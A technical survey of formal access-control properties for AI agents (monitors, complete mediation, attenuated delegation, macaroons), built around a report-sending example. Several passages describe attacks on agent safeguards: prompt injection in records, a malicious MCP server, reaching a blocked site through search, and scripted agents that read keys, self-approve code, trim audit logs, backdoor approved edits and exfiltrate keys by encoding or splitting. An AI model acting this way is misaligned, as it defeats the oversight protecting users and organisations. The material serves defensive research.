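# Formal security properties for authorising and checking AI agents' actions across distributed services

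## What does it take to authorise and check an agent's action?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or making a payment. Each tool acts on a service, which is a separately run system with its own data and access rules. A person usually gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps, so nobody knows in advance exactly which services it will use or what it will request from them. Access control for agents is the study of how to keep those steps within what the person or their organisation has allowed.

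A formal security property is a statement of one part of that requirement, exact enough to be proved about a mathematical model of the system. Most such proofs about agents date from 2025 and 2026, but the theory began in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

### The report task

Most of the difficulties arise in an ordinary office task where an agent must prepare a report from private records, have another agent review it, and send a public summary to Alice once. This task combines two published examples. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) follows a report through drafting, delegated review and release outside the organisation. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) follows the public fields of a private report to a single recipient, Alice.

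Zhou and Zhang point out that the agent needs a separate permission at each boundary the task crosses. Permission to read the records need not include permission to pass them on. The agent discloses the draft when it shows it to the reviewing agent, the records when it uses an outside company's analysis service, and the summary when it sends the final message to Alice. An outsider may also have planted text in the records instructing the agent to send the raw report, use a different address or send a second time, which security researchers call a prompt injection.

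### Who is acting, and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. In the report task, the user, the two agents and the mail service are all principals. A principal's authority is the set of effects that the rules allow it to cause. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority for one task, under stated conditions. In the report task, the grant allows one message to Alice, and the message's body must be public. A credential is data, typically a token or key, that a service accepts as evidence of authority.

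Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. A system can authenticate an agent correctly and still let it do something it shouldn't. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to summarise the issues of one engineering project, but whose credential lets it read many projects. If the agent opens a second project, the service accepts the credential and grants access, although the organisation never meant the agent to look there. Official guidance on authentication and authorisation for agents is at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US government project, has published a concept paper and a summary of the comments on it.

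### One call, from proposal to service

In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, the application installs its rules before the agent starts. The rules for the message to Alice allow at most one attempt to send it. Its address must come from a designated directory, and its body must be the output of Sanitize, a function that selects the approved fields. The agent then reads the report, runs Sanitize on it and looks up Alice. For each result it receives a handle, which is a name for a stored value that nobody can change afterwards.

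When the agent proposes to send a message, it gives the monitor one handle for the body and one for the recipient. The monitor is the trusted component between the agent and its tools. It fetches the stored values itself, so the agent cannot submit the private report under the summary's name. It checks that the body counts as public, that Sanitize produced it, and that the recipient matches the directory's address. It also checks that an attempt remains under both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application. A call that fails any check never reaches the mail tool. If the call passes, the monitor deducts the attempt before it runs the tool. The attempt counts even if the tool then fails, because the message may have gone out despite the error.

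The mail service also requires a token. Millstone and colleagues keep it behind the monitor, out of the agent's reach, because an agent that held it could call the service directly. The service then makes its own check. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard way to connect agents to tools, requires a server to confirm that the issuer meant the token for that server. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the tool's server must still decide whether to grant access to the token's holder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so these checks apply only where developers have chosen to use them.

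The two checks use different information. If the token carries only a general permission to send mail, the service has no record of Alice, Sanitize or the single attempt, so only the monitor enforces those limits.

### Executions and safety properties

Proving that the limits hold requires a model of the system as states and transitions. A state records everything relevant at one moment, such as the stored values, the attempts left and the messages sent. A transition is one step from a state to the next. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single action in the previous one. An execution that stops is represented by repeating its last state forever. A property is a set of executions, and a system has the property if all of its executions belong to the set.

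Informally, a safety property rules out some bad thing. The formal definition adds that the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. A property $P$ is a safety property if and only if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^{\omega}:\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0\;\; \forall \beta \in S^{\omega}:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $S^{\omega}$ is the set of all infinite sequences of states, $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the execution $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any continuation. "Alice receives at most one message" is a safety property, because a finite execution with two messages has already violated it. "Alice eventually receives the summary" is different: at any moment before delivery, the message may still come. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, and they proved that every property is the intersection of a safety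 property and a liveness property. The instruction to send the summary once splits in just this way, into "at most once" and "at some point".

Safety proofs use an invariant, a statement true in every state the system can reach. For the message to Alice, let $n$ be the number of attempts that the monitor has deducted, $p$ the number of permitted calls that have yet to run, and $m$ the number of messages sent. The invariant is $m + p \le n \le 1$. All three numbers start at zero. The monitor permits a call only when $n = 0$, and then raises $n$ and $p$ together by one. The mail tool runs only for a permitted call, and each run lowers $p$ by one and raises $m$ by at most one. No other step changes these numbers, so every transition preserves the invariant and $m$ never exceeds 1. The proof fails if some other route to the mail service can raise $m$ without going through the monitor.

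*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor which watches an execution and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can base its decisions only on the steps so far, not on later steps or on what would have happened in a different execution. It can therefore enforce access control but not restrictions on information flow, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the system would have sent had the secret been different. It can enforce a cruder rule instead, such as Schneider's example of no sending after reading a file. A two-state machine is enough for this rule. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from there has no transition for a send. The rule stops later messages from carrying the file's contents, but it also makes the report task impossible, since the agent has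 to read the records before it writes to Alice. *Kairos* (2026) restates the limit for agents and proposes that the monitor hold some effects back until it can evaluate them together.

A monitor can satisfy every safety property of this kind by refusing every call, so Shivakumar and colleagues search their model for useful deliveries as well as forbidden ones.

### The reference monitor

The monitor in these designs derives from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier defences tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do.

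Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions are worthless. The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify the system. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, was too large to meet the third requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and most of it ran with the memory checks suspended. Anderson also noted that the approach depends on reliable authentication of users.

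Saltzer and Schroeder turned such experience into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings and not as absolute rules:

- keep the mechanism simple and small;
- refuse access unless a rule permits it;
- check every access to every object;
- do not rely on a secret design;
- require two keys where feasible;
- give each program the least privilege that its job needs;
- minimise the machinery that users share;
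- make protection easy to use correctly.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because the designer must have foreseen every threat. Everyday use provides little evidence, since people doing their normal work rarely try forbidden actions.

Agent systems have been slow to meet Anderson's demand for analysis. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a review from July 2026, found eleven systems with some formalism in their policies but none that verified the code enforcing those policies. The system of Shivakumar and colleagues, published a month later, partly closes this gap. The core of its monitor runs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, but the proofs don't cover the Python code around that core.

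### Why the agent may propose anything

Recent work treats the agent as Anderson's malicious user. Millstone and colleagues let it propose any call it can express, and their guarantee does not depend on whether the call comes from an attack, a model error or diligent pursuit of the task. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to attach to each call a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A small trusted program checks this proof before anything runs. The paper's theorems cover every agent and every sequence of requests, so an operator can replace the model without redoing the security proof.

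Developers often write limits on an agent's actions into its instructions. *FAVA* (2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in public repositories and found rules about the order of actions in 90% of the repositories, such as a rule that the agent must not commit code before running the tests. That rule is a valid safety property, but as text in a prompt it holds only as long as the model complies, and a successful injection can change how the model interprets it.

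In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training cannot remove this weakness. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text, with no unforgeable mark of where each part came from, so an attacker can imitate whatever cues the model has learned to trust. Their theorem states that some attacker's text will always have a non-zero probability of passing for an instruction. They only sketch the proof, and the theorem is too strong because a model that treated all text as data would escape it, though such a model would be useless. Still, nobody has a way to guarantee from inside the model that it will separate instructions from data. They also prove that if a deterministic checker outside the model correctly allows or denies every action, no model output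 can cause a denied action. This result follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the hard part is making those assumptions true of a running system.

Millstone and colleagues measured the difference in 3,621 trials with four models and mock versions of two business systems. In the main comparison, agents restrained only by a prompt leaked or received protected data, or completed a forbidden action, in 57.6% of runs. With the monitor, the figure was 0.2%. Part of that gap arises because receiving protected data counts as a failure, and a prompt cannot remove data from a reply that has already arrived. The monitor also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the share of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

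Training the model is still useful. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that if a model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. They still recommend hardening the model alongside external enforcement and user approval. The monitor enforces only what the policy contains. If the policy permits mail to Alice, the monitor allows a misleading summary built from approved fields, and only the model's own conduct or a human reader can stop it. A better-behaved model also proposes fewer calls that the monitor has to refuse, so it should complete more tasks.

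### Mediation, delegation and modification

The properties that researchers try to prove about such systems fall into three families. Complete mediation means that no protected effect (a change or disclosure that needs authorisation) can occur without passing through the monitor. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes this for agents, with the model reaching tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor that decides one request at a time. Safe delegation means that authority does not grow as one principal passes it to another. The reviewing agent needs permission to read the draft, for example, but that permission should not let it mail the draft. The third family, correct modification, covers three separate problems.

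A monitor can change a request. The monitor that Millstone and colleagues describe can narrow a database query, cap the number of records or change the values that a call would write. The changed request must stay within what the data's owner allows.

An agent can change data in several services, for instance by saving the report in one, recording the review in another and sending the summary through a third. These changes must take effect as intended, with none omitted or repeated. Zhou and Zhang describe a purchase request that times out after the service has completed the purchase, so a retry buys a second item. Retrying the message to Alice could also send it twice.

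An administrator can change the permissions. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the sending limit in the report task, every workflow that had succeeded before still succeeded, and the agent could now send Alice a second message.

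## Does every action pass through the check?

The proof that Alice receives at most one message holds only if the monitored mail tool is the agent's only way to reach her inbox. If the agent can also run shell commands, or control a browser where the user is logged in to webmail, it can send a second message while the monitor's count of attempts stays at one. The monitor will still have checked every call it received. The property that rules out such routes is called complete mediation.

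### A statement about effects

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all possible executions of the deployed system, including those in which an attacker fully controls the agent. For an execution $\sigma$, let $E(\sigma)$ be the protected effects that the agent causes, directly or through other programs, and let $A(\sigma)$ be the actions that the monitor admits. Complete mediation holds if

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma\;\; \forall e \in E(\sigma)\;\; \exists a \in A(\sigma):\quad a \prec e \;\wedge\; e \in \mathrm{eff}(a)$$

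Here $a \prec e$ means that the monitor admitted $a$ before $e$ occurred, and $\mathrm{eff}(a)$ is the set of effects that the monitor approved when it admitted $a$. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) states a stricter version, in which each effect results from exactly one successful claim of authority and the service receives exactly the approved request.

The requirement that every action pass through the check is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by watching and stopping actions, because the monitor never observes the actions that bypass it. The whole system has to be built and connected so that no action can do so.

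A monitor can check every tool call and still miss an email sent by a shell script, because the script makes no tool call. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) therefore treats two actions as equivalent if they have the same effects, whatever their names. Email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent can all carry the same data out of an organisation. If any reachable path to a protected class of effects bypasses the check, the paper's guarantee fails for that class, even if the checked path is correct.

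The formula can also fail when the action passes through the monitor, if its effect differs from the one the monitor approved. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes such a flaw in six coding assistants. They wrote to a project file that was a symbolic link (a name that points to another file). The approval dialog showed only the link's name, but the write changed a file in the user's home directory.

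### Where the check can sit

As Zhou and Zhang observe, the position of a check determines which operations are visible to it and which effects it can block.

| Position of the check | Visible there | Not visible there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the tool and its arguments | What the tool's own code then does |
| Tool gateway | Calls from every agent connected to it | Traffic that takes another route |
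| Browser's HTTP requests | The request that a click produces | Local files and browser settings |
| Process or network | Files, variables and addresses that a program uses | The meaning of permitted traffic |
| Resolved object | The actual file, program or endpoint | Secrets disguised in permitted traffic |
| Service | Every request that reaches it, by any route | The user's task and effects elsewhere |

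An agent framework may see little of what a tool server does. Many servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, with all the privileges of the agent that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) shows the code of a malicious map server that assembles an attacker's network address from character codes and contacts it instead of Google's. The agent's call looks exactly like a normal request for the details of a place.

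Bühler and colleagues' remedy is to run each server in a container that mounts only approved folders, passes on only listed environment variables and uses firewall rules to block all but the approved addresses. These restrictions don't depend on what a service does, so they can stop the map server without being written specifically for maps. But once the mail service is approved, they also allow messages to anyone, not just Alice. Bühler and colleagues accept that access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permitted policy. The container also installs the server before the firewall rules take effect, so any code that runs during installation has open network access.

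Agents that operate a browser pose a different problem, because their tool calls reveal little about what they will do. A click at one point on the screen may open an email or delete it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, blocked an agent's "navigate" tool to keep it off the site Hacker News, but the agent reached the site through a DuckDuckGo search result. They therefore check the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. Each website supplies a list, called an agent sitemap, that translates these requests into actions such as "place order". In a test on the code-hosting platform GitLab, the system blocked all 12 attacks attempted by scripts standing in for a fully compromised agent.

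A developer can intercept these requests in several places. A firewall outside the browser blocks them reliably, but it is coarse and may disrupt other programs. A modified browser gives the strongest mediation, but someone must maintain it. Meng and colleagues chose a browser extension, which is easy to install but works only if no other extension interferes with the requests. The sitemap must also list every action that matters. For actions it omits, security is the same as before the check was added, because a request can pass through the interception point without being meaningfully checked.

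Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts the check at the object itself. The agent runs in a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces. Apart from loading its own runtime and reading its own key and file metadata, the agent can only send requests through one socket to a broker, which serves as the monitor. The broker works out which file, program or network endpoint a request would actually affect, then decides whether to allow it.

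Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several designs. All of them succeeded against an agent with direct access to its tools, 66 against a list of allowed tools, and 56 against that list combined with a sandbox for the agent's commands. Against the broker without the sandbox around the agent, 12 succeeded, including all ten in which the agent ignored the broker. In these ten, the agent read a private key, altered the store of approvals to approve its own change to the code, and cut records from the audit log. The full system let two attacks succeed and held 14 for human review. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, so the figures compare designs and do not estimate how often real attacks would work. The protection also caused 3 of 46 ordinary operations and 3 of 7 longer workflows to fail.

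A check at the service covers every route to that service, including those that bypass the agent's monitor, but it may have little information on which to base a decision. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that an MCP server holds the credentials for the systems behind it and executes calls in its own context. A database may therefore have no record of which agent or user a query came from. *MAP* (2026) limits the classes of operation that can pass from the server to the database, and enforces this limit outside the server's process. The server keeps its existing credentials, so the limit holds only if the server has no other connection to the database.

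The report task needs checks in at least two of these positions. Only a check with access to the task's data can establish that Sanitize produced the message body, and only confining the agent's process can stop the agent from bypassing that check.

### The argument that a deployment must make

To establish complete mediation, a deployment has to list the protected effects, then list every credential, endpoint and process that can cause them, and then show that each of these leads through the monitor or is closed to the agent. If $R$ is the set of routes that really exist and $I$ is the inventory, the argument needs

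$$R \subseteq I \quad\text{and}\quad \forall r \in I:\;\; \mathrm{mediated}(r) \,\vee\, \mathrm{closed}(r)$$

Every protected effect uses some route in $R$, which must then appear in $I$. A closed route cannot carry the effect, so the effect must have passed through the monitor. If the monitor also correctly identifies each action's effects, complete mediation follows.

In the report task, the protected effects are the message to Alice and any disclosure of the records. The inventory would include the mail token, any saved webmail session, network access to other mail servers, calendar invitations that can carry text, the outside analysis service and the reviewing agent's tools. It would also include the AI model if another company runs it. Majid (2026) points out in *HGC* that sending a confidential document to a cloud model is a disclosure that needs its own decision, even if the model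 never calls a tool.

Tong and colleagues call this requirement the deployment closure obligation. Every credential, endpoint, process, socket or other path that can produce a protected effect must pass through a registered adapter, which holds the credential and makes the final check, or through an equivalent check built into the tool. A maintainer owns the inventory of these paths and gives it a new version number whenever a credential, endpoint, process or outgoing network route changes.

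Their prototype's inventory has 39 items:

- 11 routes by which a process could obtain a credential;
- 6 endpoints of the service, including aliases, redirects and proxies;
- 6 MCP transports;
- 5 process and network routes;
- 2 kinds of MCP message;
- 6 background and administrative routes;
- 3 alternative ways of naming the same resource.

Automated probes found that 20 of the items were present and passed their checks, and the other 19 did not exist in this deployment. As a control, the researchers gave the service's credential to a separate process outside the protected system, and that process made the same change without approval.

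These probes support the second half of the formula, that every listed route is mediated or closed. They do not establish the first half, $R \subseteq I$, that the list includes every route. Tong and colleagues say that the prototype cannot discover a route the maintainer left out, and that one such route invalidates the guarantee. The first half is easier to defend if the sandbox denies everything by default. In Commey's design, the only routes out of the agent's process are the few exceptions written into the sandbox profile, provided the kernel enforces that profile. This argument covers only one machine. When agents work across several, the operator must also deal with the credentials each agent holds. Majid requires the organisation's system to withhold credentials, network paths and delegated routes that would let an agent bypass the check. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026)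 does this for agents that control household devices by keeping the device credentials in a trusted program at each site.

Zheng and Yang tested what happens when one route is missing from the inventory. In their system, a request passes through several components, each of which signs a record of what it changed. Before an effect can occur, a final check requires a permit for that exact action. For the test, they added a direct path to the effect and turned off the requirement that every path use the final check. The effect then occurred at once, although every signature, record and permit on the normal path still worked.

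They also removed their protections one at a time and counted how many of 128 combinations of fault and setting became exploitable. Removing complete mediation exposed 24, and no other removal exposed more. The tests ran in an in-memory simulation without an AI model, so these numbers illustrate a dependency but do not measure risk. The procedure is still useful for a real deployment, where a reviewer can leave every other mechanism on, attempt the effect by another route, and see whether it occurs. Zheng and Yang recommend that reviewers test which effects an agent can reach, as well as which tools the operator has registered.

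### Hidden tools and unchecked replies

Developers can limit an agent by leaving a tool off the list that the model receives. This makes the model less likely to propose a call to that tool, but the server may still accept the call from any program that can reach it. Another tool may have the same effect, as with the agent that reached Hacker News without "navigate".

The opposite mistake is to treat a connection as permission to use every tool behind it. An operator who connects an agent to Google's Workspace server has chosen the server but not which of its tools the model may use, and one of them might be able to delete a mailbox. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a gate on the agent's side to control which tools the model can call.

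Even a real check gives little protection if it looks only at the tool's name, because an attacker can often keep the permitted tool and change the recipient or the amount. In Zheng and Yang's simulation, a filter of this kind let all 2,560 attacks through.

Replies need to be checked as well as requests. When an agent asks for a record, the data is disclosed when the reply enters the model's context, and the request may not show how much data will come back. MCP also has channels other than tool calls. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes resources, which are data the agent retrieves; prompts, which are templates that go word for word into the model's context; and sampling, which lets a server ask the agent's program to run the model. According to Majid, Amazon's documentation describes AgentCore, a platform for running agents, as applying the gateway's policy to tool calls but not to requests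 for prompts and resources. Other controls may cover those requests.

A reply can also set off a new action. For example, a website may respond to a request by redirecting the program to a different address. Commey's broker follows each redirect only if the policy would have let the agent contact the new address without approval. Bühler and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem, in which a tool server behaves normally until it has gained the user's trust, then adds hostile instructions to a tool's description. A review of the description at installation would miss these instructions.

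### When the object changes after the check

Security researchers call the gap between a check and the act it permits a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reviews the standard example, in which a program checks a file's path and then opens the same path, but an attacker has meanwhile made it lead to another file. To prevent this, the program can obtain a stable reference to the file and use it for every step, or combine the check and the use in a single operation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) identifies "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of flaws in coding agents. For instance, a system may check a plugin's signature at installation and rely on that result every time the plugin runs.

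Commey's broker handles a request to read a file in these steps:

1. It follows any links in the path, as the operating system would, to find the actual file.
2. It records the file's device and inode number, which identify the file whatever its name.
3. It applies the policy to the file it found.
4. It opens the path one folder at a time and stops if it meets a link.
5. It compares the file it has reached with the recorded number and refuses to read if they differ.

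The broker also prevents the programs it starts from creating other processes, so the agent can't leave something running that alters the files during a later request. An attack that swapped a folder for a link succeeded in all ten trials with neither this restriction nor the folder-by-folder opening, but never succeeded when either was in place. The guarantee assumes that nothing outside the system changes the files during a request.

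A human approval can go out of date in the same way. In an early version of Commey's system, a reviewer approved a request to read a test certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the approval to read that instead. In another case, the reviewer approved a typo fix, and the agent added a backdoor before submitting it. The system now ties each approval to the actual file or the state of the code, and lets the agent use it only once. Seven of the eight flaws Commey found during development were gaps of this kind between a name and an object, though the system was designed to close such gaps.

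Remote services have no inode number to compare, so designers use other evidence that nothing has changed. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), the server can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the relevant data when the agent prepares a change. If the hash is different when the change is due to run, the server refuses the change and the agent must get a new approval. Tong and colleagues also recheck the request and the service's state when the action is committed. Zhan and colleagues recheck each device command while holding the same lock that an order to stop the agent would need, so the order cannot take effect between the check and the command.

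Webpages make this harder because the page may lag behind the data. If an agent changes the quantity of an item and checks out at once, the page may still show the old total, and the check would compare the wrong amount with the spending limit. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down so that the page can catch up. They note that a general solution needs support from the website, such as Amazon's disabling the checkout button until the total is correct.

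In the report task, the fixed values behind the handles already prevent substitution, but they can go out of date. If Alice's address changes while the message waits for review, the monitor will send the message to the address it checked, which is no longer hers. Only looking up the address again when sending would reveal the change.

### Routes outside the guarantees

The published guarantees hold only within stated limits. Tong and colleagues exclude undeclared routes and compromised host machines. Zhan and colleagues assume complete mediation only for the task assignments, messages, results and device effects that the operator has registered. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent cannot open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools. They also exclude WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates, because their messages often use site-specific formats.

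Broad shell access is especially hard to cover, because a shell can start any program on the machine. Zheng and Yang list shell commands, direct calls to a service's software library, browser automation, remote agents and recovery procedures among the routes that a deployment must map. Their system does not find these routes by itself. Commey observes that no check on arguments can make a general interpreter safe, since the argument can be any program. The broker therefore runs interpreters only inside a sandbox that limits what the program can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also assumes that the agent is isolated.

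A sandbox around the agent does not restrict other programs that later use the agent's files. For example, an agent can save a file that the developer's editor runs automatically when it next opens the folder. All eight attacks of this type succeeded against the list of allowed tools combined with a command sandbox. Commey's system blocked three and held five for review, but it does not cover pre-existing files that developer tools run without any action by the agent.

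The two attacks that defeated Commey's full system both went through the broker. Each sent an access key to an address that the policy allowed, one by encoding the key and the other by splitting it across two requests. The broker scanned all of these requests for secrets in known formats and found none.

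## How can agents pass on authority without increasing it?

When the drafting agent in the report task asks another agent to review its work, the monitor must determine what this new principal may do. If the drafting agent could give the reviewer any permission, the reviewer could exceed the user's original limits. The usual rule, called attenuation, is that a principal may pass on only authority it already holds.

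### The subset rule

Let $G_1$ be the set of effects that the user's grant allows the first agent to cause, $G_2$ the set that the first agent passes to the second, and so on along the chain. Attenuation requires

$$G_{i+1} \subseteq G_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

By induction, $G_n \subseteq G_1$, so the last agent holds no more authority than the user first granted. The claim is trivial for a chain of one agent, and if it holds for agent $k$, then $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k \subseteq G_1$. The result holds for chains of any length, however the agents behave, as long as something outside them enforces the rule that $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k$.

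In the report task, suppose that the reviewing agent asks an outside analysis agent to check the figures in the draft. The user could also delete the records or write to anyone, but grants neither permission. The three handovers, or hops, pass on these sets:

- user to drafting agent: $G_1$ = {read records, read draft text, read draft figures, comment on draft, send summary to Alice};
- drafting agent to reviewing agent: $G_2$ = {read draft text, read draft figures, comment on draft};
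- reviewing agent to analysis agent: $G_3$ = {read draft figures}.

If the analysis agent asks the reviewer for access to the records so that it can recalculate a figure, the check compares the request with $G_2$ and refuses it, even though $G_1$ includes the permission. Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that a permission dropped at one hop cannot reappear at a later one. The drafting agent still holds that permission, so it could give the analysis agent access directly.

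The rule does not restrict who receives authority or how far it travels. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) therefore lets a delegator limit how many more times the authority can be passed on, with zero forbidding any further delegation. The rule also does not divide a limit among recipients. If the drafting agent passed its permission for one attempt to mail Alice to two other agents, neither would hold more authority than the drafting agent did, but together they could send two messages unless the monitor kept a common count.

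A program can easily test whether one list of separate permissions is a subset of another, but real scopes are often harder to compare. "Comment on the March proposal" is narrower than "edit the proposals folder" only if commenting counts as part of editing and the proposal is in that folder. Ibrahim and Li conclude that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes and each domain has to supply its own.

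### Why the rules must be restricted

Most systems also have rules that add permissions. A file's owner can share it, and an administrator can create an account and give it access. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system with such rules, whether someone might eventually obtain a right that they should not have.

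Their model is a table with a row for each subject (typically a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells, then carries out a fixed list of steps, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. One of their example commands lets a file's owner give another program the right to read it. The table is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not contain it.

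The proof makes such a table imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and its symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject for the square that the machine is reading also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. Ownership links each subject to the next, and a command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. At most one command applies at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

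Some restrictions make the safety question decidable. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. If no command can create a subject or object, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially. Safety remains undecidable if commands cannot remove rights, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

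Harrison and colleagues stressed that designers can still prove a particular system safe. Attenuation makes one such proof easy. If delegation under the subset rule is the only way to pass on authority, no agent in the chain can obtain a permission outside $G_1$, however many agents are created. The proof fails if $G_1$ includes the power to edit the policy or create accounts, because an agent could then use a rule that adds permissions.

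### A service that signs each delegation

A trusted service can enforce the subset rule if every delegation goes through it. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for chains of agents that cross US federal agencies and their contractors. An agent cannot create a valid token for another agent. It has to ask the service, which checks the request and signs a new token if the request passes. The token names both agents and contains the permitted actions, the policy constraints, an expiry time and a hash of the previous token.

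If $G_i$ is the set of permitted actions in token $i$, $P_i$ is its set of policy constraints, and $h_i$ is the hash it contains, the service enforces

$$G_{i+1} \subseteq G_i, \qquad P_1 \subseteq P_i, \qquad h_{i+1} = H(\text{token}_i)$$

Removing a permission from a token reduces its authority, but removing a constraint, such as a rule against sending personal data to a less trusted agent, increases it. When a delegation chain enters another organisation, the service therefore keeps the original constraints and adds those of the new organisation.

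As Patil states it, this rule protects only the constraints from the start of the chain. If an agency passes a task to a contractor, which passes it to a cloud company, the constraints the contractor added could disappear at the last hop without violating $P_1 \subseteq P_i$. Requiring $P_i \subseteq P_{i+1}$ at every hop would preserve those constraints.

The hashes let an auditor trace any action back to the user, one token at a time. If someone alters an old token, its hash no longer matches the one in the next token. The hashes do not prove that authority narrowed, because they could also link a chain of ever broader tokens. Only the service's check before signing prevents such a chain.

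In Patil's example, an intake agent for disability benefits is allowed to read records and query eligibility. It delegates only the permission to read records to a second agent. When the second agent tries to send data to an outside address, a proxy blocks the call because that operation is not listed under the permission to read records.

Patil describes these properties as "enforced by construction" because Patil's service does not sign anything that would violate them. The guarantee therefore depends on the service's code being correct and its signing key being protected. The service also tests whether each subtask fits the user's intent, but that test can only estimate the probability that it does.

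### Tokens that their holders can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone, so a central service doesn't have to take part in every handover. A macaroon begins with broad authority over one service, and each holder can add conditions, called caveats, before passing it on.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The service chooses a secret key $K$ and an identifier $id$, then computes the first code. Each caveat $c_i$ produces a new code, with the previous one as the key:

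$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest code, $s_n$. A holder can add another caveat by using $s_n$ as the key to compute $s_{n+1}$, then pass on the new macaroon with $s_{n+1}$ in place of $s_n$. The recipient cannot remove that caveat, because that would require $s_n$, which nobody can work out from $s_{n+1}$. When someone presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the whole chain from $K$, compares the result with the code in the macaroon, and checks every caveat against the request.

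Let $A_n$ be the set of requests that a macaroon with $n$ caveats allows, and $R(c)$ the set of requests that satisfy caveat $c$. Since every caveat must hold,

$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cap R(c_{n+1}) \subseteq A_n$$

Even a badly chosen caveat cannot add authority. If one caveat restricts mail to Alice and a later one permits any recipient, Alice remains the only possible recipient. Nobody has to compare two scopes to establish that authority has not increased, which avoids the difficulty that Ibrahim and Li describe.

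In the report task, the monitor could take a general macaroon from the mail service and add caveats for Alice's address and an expiry time. The mail service would then enforce both limits itself.

The mail service still couldn't verify that Sanitize had produced the message, but a macaroon can require evidence from a third party. The macaroon carries two encrypted copies of a fresh key, one for the third party and one for the target service. If the condition is met, the third party uses the key to create a second macaroon, which the client presents with the first. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, a forum gives a user, Bob, access to one item in a storage service if an authentication service confirms his login. The storage service needs no connection to the authentication service and doesn't learn who Bob is.

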